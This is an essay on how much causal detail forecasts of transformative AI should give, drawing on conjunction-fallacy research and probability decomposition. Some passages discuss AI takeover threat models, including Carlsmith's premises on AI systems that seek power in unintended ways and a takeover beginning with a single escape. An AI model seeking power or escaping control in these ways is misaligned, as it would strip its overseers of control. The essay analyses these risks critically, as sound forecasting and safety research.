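# How Much Mechanistic Detail Should Scenario Forecasts of Transformative AI Give?

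## What is a scenario forecast, and what counts as mechanistic detail?

A scenario forecast is a story about how the future could unfold, offered at least partly as a prediction. Researchers, company heads and their critics use such stories to argue about transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of the stories end in catastrophe, often through a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Others end in cured diseases and widespread wealth. Both kinds draw the complaint that the storyteller names a powerful technology and an outcome but doesn't explain how one leads to the other.

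Critics of catastrophe scenarios ask how exactly AI would take over. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) write that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in vague terms, which shows that catastrophe is conceivable but gives no guidance on what to do. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI agent with the wrong objectives could clash with human interests. Dubber and Lazar object that this warning leaves out the "operational mechanism" by which the agent would turn that clash into large-scale damage. They take the risk of catastrophe seriously themselves, and spend the rest of the paper describing their own route to it, through autonomous military cyber-weapons.

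On the other side, critics ask how AI would cure disease or make everyone rich. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call "artificial general intelligence" a vague label for a technology that will "somehow" bring endless abundance. In September 2026 Elon Musk told reporters at the White House that AI and robots would probably bring a universal high income, and better medical care for everyone than he gets himself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, a reporter replied, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs have always changed, which does not explain who would pay the income. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had recently written that curing most human disease might be possible in five to ten years. Huffington (2026), in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, contrasts this with the view of the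 cardiologist Eric Topol, who sees "no precedent" for new drugs changing everything in that time.

These critics want mechanistic detail, meaning a statement of which causes produce which effects, through which actors and steps. How much they can reasonably expect depends partly on what the scenario is for.

### Three uses of a scenario

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether the user wants to predict what will happen, explore what can happen, or plan how to reach a given target. But they note that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, early developers of the method, would not have called a prediction a scenario.

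There are AI scenarios of each kind. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027, published in 2025, as a month-by-month best guess at what would happen. The British government has used AI scenarios to explore what could happen. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger did the same in *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), collecting short stories from 119 people about harm that generative AI might do to the news five years in the future. AI 2040: Plan A is a recommendation in story form.

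The three uses require writers to support different claims. Someone who predicts must claim that the events described are more likely than the alternatives, or at least likely enough to matter. Someone who explores needs only to show that the story is plausible, meaning that it could happen given what people know. This is the usual test among scenario planners, and it doesn't require a probability. Kieslich and colleagues state explicitly that their kind of scenario writing does not try to predict. Someone who plans can ignore how likely people are to adopt the plan, but must show that its steps would reach the target if people took them.

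One document can serve more than one of these purposes, as Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge, and teaching material from Aalto University treats the types as rough reference points. Combining purposes is a problem when an author defends a scenario as merely possible, then draws conclusions that follow only if it is probable.

### Levels of detail

The same claim can come with very little mechanism or a great deal. The claim that AI will speed up drug approval is a fairly neutral example. According to Shrivastav in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease*, the discovery of a promising molecule is followed by laboratory experiments, animal tests, human trials and a regulator's assessment, which together take up much of a cycle of ten to twelve years. The table gives invented versions of the claim at five levels of detail.

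| Level | The drug example |
|---|---|
| Bare outcome | In 2040 a new medicine takes half as long to reach patients as it does today. |
| Outcome with a named cause | AI halves the time a new medicine takes to reach patients. |
| Sketch with gaps marked | AI finds promising molecules in months. Human trials then get shorter, by means nobody has yet worked out. AI also checks the application, so the regulator decides sooner. |
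| Full pathway with actors and incentives | Drug firms use AI to find a blood marker that shows early whether a drug works. They want one because every year of trials uses up a year of patent protection. The regulator, under pressure from patients' groups, accepts the marker as evidence, and trials end sooner. |
| Dated narrative with numbers | In March 2031 a firm in Basel asks the regulator to accept such a marker for a kidney drug. The regulator agrees in October. Trials that took six years now take three, and by 2040 the average time from first research to approval has dropped from eleven years to five and a half. |

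The second row adds the word "AI" to the first, but hardly any detail about how AI would have its effect. Philosophers of science call the missing part a mechanism, which Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In a mechanism drawn as A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity that explains how one stage leads to the next. If nobody can specify that activity, the explanation has a gap. Machamer and colleagues borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the word "cause" means little until someone replaces it with a more specific verb, such as "push", "carry" or "burn". The word "accelerate" in "AI will accelerate drug approval" needs replacing in much the same way.

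Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls such words filler terms. In his examples from neuroscience, writers say that a part of the brain "encodes" or "processes" something without knowing what the activity is. An account with such gaps is a mechanism sketch. Craver thinks a black box or a question mark in a sketch is harmless when it holds a place for later work. But when a filler term covers the gap and people forget that it was provisional, they have only an illusion of understanding.

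The third row of the table is a sketch that openly leaves one step unexplained, the human trials. If "AI transforms clinical trials" replaced "by means nobody has yet worked out", the step would be just as unexplained, but the omission would be harder to notice. This is also the step that doubters attack. A writer for The Next Web (2026) insisted that AI cannot turn a five-year trial into a five-month one, however fast it screens molecules. Takeover stories also use filler terms, such as "outsmart" and "seize control".

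A short account can be a schema rather than a sketch. Machamer and colleagues use "schema" for an abstract description whose blanks scientists can fill with known parts and activities. James Watson's diagram of how cells make proteins shows DNA leading to RNA and RNA to protein, and little else, but a biologist can explain the steps behind each arrow. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a busier diagram of the same process that included the energy supply and the activation of amino acids (the units that make up a protein), but no step that would put the amino acids in order. A forecast's length is therefore a poor guide to how much mechanism its author can supply. It is better to pick one causal step and ask the author to explain how it would happen.

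Dates and numbers are also distinct from mechanistic detail. They make a forecast easier to check against events, but an author could write "nine years in 2033, seven in 2036" without explaining why. The fifth row is more mechanistic than the second only because it contains the fourth.

### Load-bearing steps and decorative details

Much of the detail that the dated narrative adds is decorative, meaning that it makes the story vivid but could change without affecting the conclusion. The story could be set in Boston instead of Basel, and the kidney drug could be a heart drug, and approval would still take half as long. A step is load-bearing if the conclusion no longer follows without it.

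The distinction has a history in military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. In this method, an assumption is important if its negation would significantly change the plan. Dewar's later book of the same name uses the term "load-bearing" instead and illustrates it with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. If the point of the dinner is to see one particular guest, the plan depends on that guest being free.

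A reader can test a scenario the same way, by changing one detail, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the conclusion survives. Take an invented split of the eleven years in the example: three for discovery and laboratory work, one for animal tests, six for human trials and one for the regulator's review. If AI eliminated the first three years and changed nothing else, approval would take eight years, a saving of 27 per cent. If it also eliminated the animal tests and the review, the six years of trials would remain, still more than half of the original eleven. Any scenario in which AI halves the time to approval must therefore shorten the trials, so that step is load-bearing.

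But it is necessary for that conclusion, though perhaps not for a weaker one. An author who claimed only that drugs will arrive two years sooner could assume that discovery takes one year instead of three and leave trials unchanged. A critic therefore has to work out what the scenario is meant to show before objecting that a step is missing.

The blood marker belongs to one pathway, meaning one particular chain of steps to an outcome that other chains might also reach. Firms might instead shorten trials by using AI to find suitable patients faster, so the halving could still happen even if regulators never accept the marker. But every pathway requires shorter trials, so evidence that trials cannot get much shorter by any means would rule out the halving.

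The test can also mislead if a reader changes only one thing at a time. A story might include both the marker and the faster recruitment, when either alone would save enough time. Each then looks decorative because the conclusion stands without it, but the conclusion fails if both are removed. When a scenario contains a backup like this, the reader has to remove the backup too.

Dewar also asks how likely an assumption is to fail. Plans for a first date and for a spouse's birthday depend equally on the guest being free on Friday, but that assumption is much more likely to fail for the first date. He thinks a significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unstated, and that most are either safe or unimportant. The dangerous ones are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In the drug story, the firms' wish for faster approval is load-bearing but almost certain to hold.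 The regulator's consent is load-bearing and open to real doubt, so an author with one paragraph to spare should use it to address that consent.

Decorative detail is still useful. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong describe concrete stories about AI risk as a way to make abstract risks more tangible (*AI Risk Concrete Stories*), and a detail such as a named city helps with that. But a scenario can be vivid without having plausible mechanisms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that AI 2027 was masterful at making things vivid, but found its causal mechanisms less and less plausible as the story went on (Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*).

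### How-possibly and how-actually

A person who asks "how exactly?" may want to know how something could happen or how it actually does. In the 1950s, the philosopher of history William Dray drew attention to explanations of how something could possibly have happened. Such an explanation answers someone who believes the event could not have happened by describing a way around the apparent obstacle. It need not show that the event had to happen. Craver uses related terms for scientific models. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about parts and activities that would produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the parts and activities that really do produce it. He points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. He places how-plausibly models between the two, and these fit more or less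 well with what scientists know about the parts.

Craver is writing about things that already exist, such as nerve cells, which an investigator can open up and examine. A forecaster can't examine an event in 2040, so the closest they can come to a how-actually account is a claim about which pathway events will take, with a probability.

A sceptic who sees no route from present-day software to human extinction is asking a how-possibly question. One coherent pathway answers it, even if the author thinks a different pathway more likely. Likewise, the blood marker is a sufficient answer for someone who cannot imagine what AI would do to shorten a drug trial. Dubber and Lazar are asking for more than a possible pathway, since they complain that a conceivable catastrophe gives no one guidance on how to act. Topol is too, because he doubts what new drugs will do within ten years, and a route that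 might work some day would not meet that objection.

How-possibly stories are also easy to make up. In *Takeover Not Required* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could end humanity, argues against optimists that one can almost always construct a plausible-sounding story in which things go well. MIRI advises starting from the world as it is, running events forward without convenient miracles, and asking what one expects to see. That seems right, and it applies equally to stories in which things go badly. Describing a pathway to an outcome can rebut the claim that the outcome is impossible, but it does much less to show that the outcome is likely.

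Even a how-actually account has to stop at some level of detail. Machamer and colleagues say descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in whatever a field accepts as unproblematic for its purposes; molecular biologists stop at molecules and chemical bonds and rarely go down to quantum physics. Craver thinks a complete description would be too unwieldy to use, and that the right degree of abstraction depends on what the model is for. He also denies that more detail always makes a better explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*.

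None of this gives a rule for how much detail is enough. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that philosophers of mechanism have said little beyond the slogan that some explanations show how things work, and that their proposed standards fail to separate acceptable explanations from plainly inadequate ones. A similar problem arises in arguments about AI. Unless a critic names the step in doubt and what would settle it, a forecaster can answer a demand to "say how" with one more layer of detail, and the critic can always ask for the layer below.

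## Why can added detail make a forecast more convincing and less probable?

Under the conjunction rule of probability, "A and B" can never be more probable than "A" alone, because any future in which both happen is also one in which A happens. Adding B to a forecast can therefore only rule futures out.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that by 2040 new medicines will reach patients in half the time, and that regulators have accepted the blood marker in 30 per cent of the futures where this happens. The forecast that regulators accept the marker and times halve then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. The other 14 percentage points belong to futures in which times halve but regulators have not accepted the marker. Incidental details lower the probability too. If the first firm to apply is in Basel in one out of ten of the futures where both events happen, a story that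 includes Basel has a probability of 0.6 per cent.

Many readers will still find the marker story easier to believe than the bare forecast because it gives the halving a cause. If they also judge it more probable because it fits better, they commit the conjunction fallacy.

### Linda and the forecasters in Istanbul

The best-known evidence for the fallacy comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Between 85 and 90 per cent ranked the second of these as more probable. Doctoral students with advanced training in probability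 and decision theory did about as badly as undergraduates with none.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the mistake harder to commit. When 142 students saw only the two statements, 85 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller. When the shorter statement included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent still rated the longer one as more probable. When asked which statement they would bet on, 56 per cent picked the longer one. In a rating version given to graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake.

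The proposed explanation is that people judge probability by representativeness, or how well something matches a mental model. Linda resembles a feminist far more than a bank teller, so mentioning feminism improves the match. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

In a forecast, a plausible cause can have the same effect as a personality sketch. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent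 for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion with the suspension. Both figures are very low, but the one for the more detailed version is over three times as high.

The same researchers found a smaller gap when they asked about American oil consumption. Respondents gave a 30 per cent fall a probability of 0.22 per cent, and gave the same fall together with a dramatic price rise 0.36 per cent. The researchers suspect that people who imagine such a fall already have a price rise in mind, so mentioning it adds little. In questions about crimes, they found that mentioning a motive made an act seem more likely when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely itself and did not come to mind unprompted. A scenario writer would want much the same qualities in a causal step.

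Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version. People who compare the two versions side by side might take the bare one to mean a suspension without an invasion, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this can't explain the Istanbul estimates. The design shows that the two sets of estimates can't both be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The invasion story may have led people to estimate too high, or those who saw the bare version may have failed to think of Poland, making their 0.14 per cent too low. Relations did not break in 1983, but that outcome is about equally compatible with both figures.

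The second possibility matters for scenarios, because a detail can give readers information they lacked. Suppose that regulators accept the blood marker in 8 per cent of all futures, and that approval times halve in three-quarters of those, or 6 per cent of the total. Now suppose a reader learns from a scenario that the chance of acceptance is 16 per cent instead of 8. If nothing else changes, they should raise their estimate for the halving from 20 per cent to about 25. The probability of acceptance and halving together also rises, from 6 per cent to 12, but it stays below the probability of the halving alone. A good scenario can therefore give readers reason to think its ending more likely, though the whole story is never more likely than the ending.

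### Why a smooth story seems likely

Two years earlier, Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggested how people judge events that they cannot match to a stereotype. They imagine the present situation running forward, as if it were a computer model, and judge an outcome more probable the more easily they can reach it. On this account, a good scenario moves from the present to its ending by steps that each seem normal.

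Kahneman and Tversky suggested, from informal observation, that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on its number of links. If so, a scenario with ten plausible steps will seem about as likely as one with three, although each added uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole scenario.

Kahneman and Tversky also predicted two biases that they had not yet tested experimentally. They expected people to overrate outcomes that come about through dramatic events and underrate those that come about through slow, incremental change. They also expected people to favour an outcome with one plausible story behind it over an outcome that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. They were thinking of plans, which succeed along one route that the planner can picture but can fail through many different surprises. If they are right, people will overrate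 a forecast in which one laboratory's breakthrough transforms medicine relative to a forecast of ten years of patchy adoption, and an AI takeover that starts with a single escape relative to a gradual loss of control.

### Are people answering a different question?

Some psychologists deny that the Linda answers are errors. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) argues that participants have good reason to give "probable" an everyday meaning, such as "plausible" or "credible", instead of its mathematical one. An experimenter who describes Linda at length presumably wants people to use the description. It is useless under the mathematical meaning, since anyone can apply the conjunction rule without reading it.

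Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to paraphrase "probability" for someone who did not know the word. Fifteen of the students broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In another version, students read about 200 women who fit a description like Linda's and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in the next. When the researchers instead asked for the probability that one of the 200 women, chosen at random, was a bank teller and the probability that she was both, 67 per cent broke the rule.

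Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect when they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many out of 100 men. Hertwig and Gigerenzer agree with Tversky and Kahneman that asking for frequencies helps when people see both questions, but they disagree about why. Tversky and Kahneman think that picturing individual people makes it obvious that one group contains the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that "how many" leaves less room for misunderstanding than "how probable".

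Their objection also applies to readers of scenarios. Someone who calls a detailed AI scenario "more likely" may mean only that it makes better sense than the bare claim. That isn't a mistake in arithmetic unless the person then uses the judgement as a probability, for instance to decide how much a government should spend on preparing. The Istanbul forecasters are harder to excuse this way because they answered on a percentage scale.

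Another suggestion is that people hear "A and B" as "B, given A". In the drug example, a reader who ought to say 6 per cent would then say 75, the share of marker futures in which approval times halve. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by asking another group what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. The average answer was 59 per cent. Students who had committed the fallacy in the original version had put the combination at 45 per cent on average, so they had not simply swapped one question for the other. Tversky and Kahneman think instead that the conditional figure comes to mind first and pulls the estimate up. This seems a particular risk with scenarios, which describe each event as following from the one before, because a reader can agree that every step would follow and forget to ask how likely the first event is.

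Kahneman and Hertwig tested part of their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. By then they also disagreed about the word "and". Hertwig thought that some participants took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean both groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the conjunction effect to disappear with the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are active feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three experiments in which each participant was given only one of the target categories and estimated how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to it. Some participants also estimated unrelated "filler" categories, such as schoolteachers. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity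 do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the version without fillers with 1,032 people online. The table gives the average estimates.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Wording with "and" | Wording with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one filler | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no fillers | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five fillers | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
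| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no fillers | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held with fillers and Hertwig's held without them, which neither had foreseen. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor. Kahneman accepted that some conditions override representativeness, and guessed that people read a phrase more carefully when it appears alone. The larger replication then removed most of the support for Hertwig's reading, because the wording made no difference even without fillers. But Chandrashekar and colleagues also found no effect for a second character, a rebellious dropout called James whom participants had to picture as a Republican and an artist. Mellers and colleagues had found an effect for James only in some conditions.

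The fallacy therefore seems to be real but to depend on the material, so we can't assume that an AI scenario has inflated its readers' estimates just because it is detailed. Still, the experiments with separate groups are the closest to ordinary reading, because readers of a long scenario rarely have a one-line version to compare it with.

### What imagining an outcome does

Other experimenters asked people to imagine an outcome themselves instead of judging a description someone else had written. Before the 1976 American election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining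 a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game but did not change their predictions of the team's record.

Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Explaining it made no further difference, so he thought that an event seems more likely simply because it has become easier to picture. Koehler (1991) reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and confirmed the general pattern, but explained it differently. In his view, people imagine or explain a possibility by temporarily assuming that it is true and checking how well it accounts for what they know, and any task that requires this assumption will raise their confidence. Reading a scenario that narrates 2031 in the past tense seems to be such a task.

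A second story can undo the effect. Hirt and Markman (1995) asked some participants to explain one hypothetical outcome and others to explain two. Those who explained two did not show the usual rise in confidence. The second outcome had to seem plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first. Adding a happy ending to a takeover scenario for balance may therefore do little to lower readers' confidence in the takeover if they find the happy ending implausible.

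Scenario planners usually present several futures for this reason. They also try to counter a different bias, people's tendency to give too narrow a range for an uncertain quantity. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) ran two experiments on how scenarios affect such ranges and two on whether people's beliefs are consistent with one another. He concluded that scenario planning works by using one set of biases to offset another. The conjunction fallacy makes unfamiliar futures seem more likely than they should, which counteracts overconfidence in the familiar one.

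The evidence on whether scenarios make people more confident is mixed. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, measured people's stated confidence separately from the width of their ranges. Scenarios tended to raise confidence, but people who read conflicting ones gave wider ranges. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found no overall rise or fall in confidence in three field experiments with experts. The experts' judgement of an investment changed according to how it fared in the scenario they had considered. This suggests that the choice of scenarios matters more than whether people use scenarios at all.

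### Unpacking

A writer can also add detail by listing the ways in which something could happen. "Approval times halve" and "approval times halve through a blood marker, faster recruitment or some other means" describe the same event, so they have the same probability. But people often give the longer description a higher one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained why in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that the judged probability of A rather than B is

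P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that its description brings to mind. Breaking a description into parts, which they called unpacking, tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid.

In one of their studies, students judged the chances that a randomly chosen death had various causes. On average, they gave "natural causes" 58 per cent, but they gave heart disease, cancer and other natural causes a total of 73 per cent. Unpacking the category in this way brought the estimate closer to the true figure of about 92 per cent. Unpacking unnatural causes raised the estimate from 32 per cent to 53 per cent, even further from the true figure of about 8 per cent.

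The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to unpack both outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bare description of the halving has a support of 20 and "approval times do not halve" has 80, so a reader gives the halving a 20 per cent chance. If an enthusiast lists several routes to the halving and its support grows to 30, the reader's estimate rises to 30/110, or 27 per cent, though the reader has perhaps learned nothing new. If a sceptic then lists ways in which trials could stay long, and support for that side grows to 120, the estimate returns to 30/150, or 20 per cent. In practice the two lists need not balance so neatly, but unpacking only one side gives it an advantage unrelated to the evidence.

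Unpacking both sides can instead lead people to give mutually exclusive futures probabilities that add up to more than one, which is impossible. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan worked through scenarios for those countries' futures. They judged each scenario more likely as they considered it in detail, but didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough to keep the total at one. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had the better forecasting records, inflated their probabilities more than the hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Tetlock took this as a warning that open-minded people can talk themselves into too many possibilities.

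### When people have to explain how

Asking for mechanism can still be useful, because it can show people how little they know. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil call this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They found a smaller drop for geographical facts, and none for the plots of films, which people could retell about as well as they expected. A reader who can retell an AI scenario fluently may similarly be unable to explain any of its steps.

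Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. Americans who had to explain in detail how a policy such as a flat tax or a carbon-trading scheme would produce its effects reported understanding it less well afterwards, and their views became more moderate. Those who instead listed reasons for their view did not become more moderate. The moderating effect, which was the more important finding, has not held up well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) closely repeated the experiments in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Their participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were no less extreme.

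None of these studies measured the probabilities that people give to future events, so applying their results to scenario forecasts is a guess. The type of explanation probably matters. Carroll's students could explain a Carter victory with any reasons that came to mind, and nothing in the task would have exposed a missing step. Someone explaining a flush toilet has to say how the water gets from the cistern to the bowl, which can expose one. A scenario writer can give either kind of explanation. "The regulator, under pressure from patients' groups, accepts the marker" is enough for a story, but a writer who had to describe what evidence the regulator would require, and who would collect it, might find that they did not know.

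### Reading and writing scenarios

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on its probability, but they warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability. A reader can heed this warning by writing down a probability for the outcome alone before reading the scenario. If their estimate is higher afterwards, they can look for the detail that raised it and ask whether it gave them new information or was only vivid.

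In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky recommends treating every added detail as a burden and asking how the author knows it. He gives the example of a forecast of nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by an international control agreement, and asks why it should be China. He also warns that authors often support one claim in a package and let that support seem to cover the rest. The advice works well for steps that the forecast's conclusion depends on. It is too harsh on decorative details if the author doesn't mean them as predictions, since a writer can set a story in Basel without claiming that Basel is likely. Marcus has used the Linda problem against AI 2027, and whether that is fair depends partly on which details its authors meant as predictions.

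The conjunction rule also doesn't justify dismissing an outcome because one story about it is improbable. The marker story has a probability of only 6 per cent, but the halving has a probability of 20 per cent, so a critic who completely refuted the marker story would still have to address the other 14 percentage points. A risk assessor would make the same mistake by concluding that a design is safe because a few very specific accidents are each extremely unlikely, since any such accident is improbable in unsafe designs too.

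Writers can prevent much of the confusion by giving two numbers, one for the outcome by any route and a lower one for the pathway they describe. They can also ask for estimates in a way that makes mistakes easier to notice. In the health survey, the share who committed the fallacy fell from 65 to 11 per cent when Tversky and Kahneman asked for counts out of 100 men and had the students estimate the number over 55 separately. A forecaster can likewise imagine 100 futures and count those in which regulators accept the marker, those in which approval times halve, and those in which both happen. The counts will still be guesses, but a writer who puts 10 futures in the second group and 12 in the third will see at once that something is wrong.

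## What happens when a scenario is split into steps and the odds are multiplied?

An author who has written out a pathway can put a probability on each step and calculate the chance of the whole. The formula is

P(A1 and A2 and … and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × P(A3 | A1 and A2) × … × P(An | all the earlier steps)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the chance of a step in those futures where every earlier step has already happened. In the blood-marker example, regulators accept the marker in 8 per cent of futures and approval times halve in 75 per cent of those, so both happen in 6 per cent. Multiplying 8 per cent by the overall chance of a halving, 20 per cent, would ignore the connection between the steps and give 1.6 per cent, nearly four times too low.

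An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion requires every one of several steps to hold. If six steps each have an 80 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, the chance that all six hold is 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 53 per cent, so a modest disagreement about every step doubles the result. An argument is disjunctive if any one of several pathways is enough. If three independent pathways each have a 26 per cent chance, there is about a 40 per cent chance that all three fail, and so about a 60 per cent chance of the outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that real disasters mix the two structures. For example, a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone.

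Assuming that pathways are independent usually overstates the chance that at least one succeeds, because pathways to the same outcome tend to share steps and causes. Suppose that each of the three pathways has six steps at 80 per cent, and that all three begin with the same three steps. The shared steps have a 51 per cent chance of all succeeding. If they do, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one pathway completes its own last three steps, so the total is 45 per cent. If the pathways share five of their six steps, the total drops to 33 per cent, not much more than for one pathway alone. If no two pathways could happen together, their probabilities would add up to 78 per cent, but pathways rarely exclude one another when fast progress in AI would help all of them.

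### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the formula to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. The table gives his premises, the chance he put on each given the earlier ones, and the running product.

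| Premise | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power would do for it. | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it. | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
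| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The running product shows that Carlsmith thought a trillion-dollar failure nearly three times as likely as a catastrophe, because he expected people to contain many such failures. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but a loss of that size is still far short of the end of human control. The table also shows which disagreements matter to the total. Raising the last premise to certainty hardly changes it, but doubling the probability of the third or fifth premise doubles it.

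Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to over 10 per cent. He treated the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

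### A ten-step forecast, three years on

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the odds of ten steps and reached 0.4 per cent. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour, and is already in use on a large scale. This is a much stricter definition than AI with an effect as large as the industrial revolution. It excludes a machine as intelligent as a person that costs too much to replace most workers.

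| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns jobs faster than humans do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Firms build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
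| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

By late 2026 there is some evidence on most of these steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the algorithms only a 60 per cent chance because walking, driving and reading medical scans had stayed hard for AI for years. They gave fast learning only 40 per cent because people acquire skills over decades, one experience at a time, and an AI that learned the same way would miss the deadline. AI systems have since become very good at programming and mathematics without decades of practice, so both estimates look low for that kind of work. But a computer can check a program or a proof quickly, while an AI chef, in their example, can't bake a hundred soufflés one at a time any faster than a person can.

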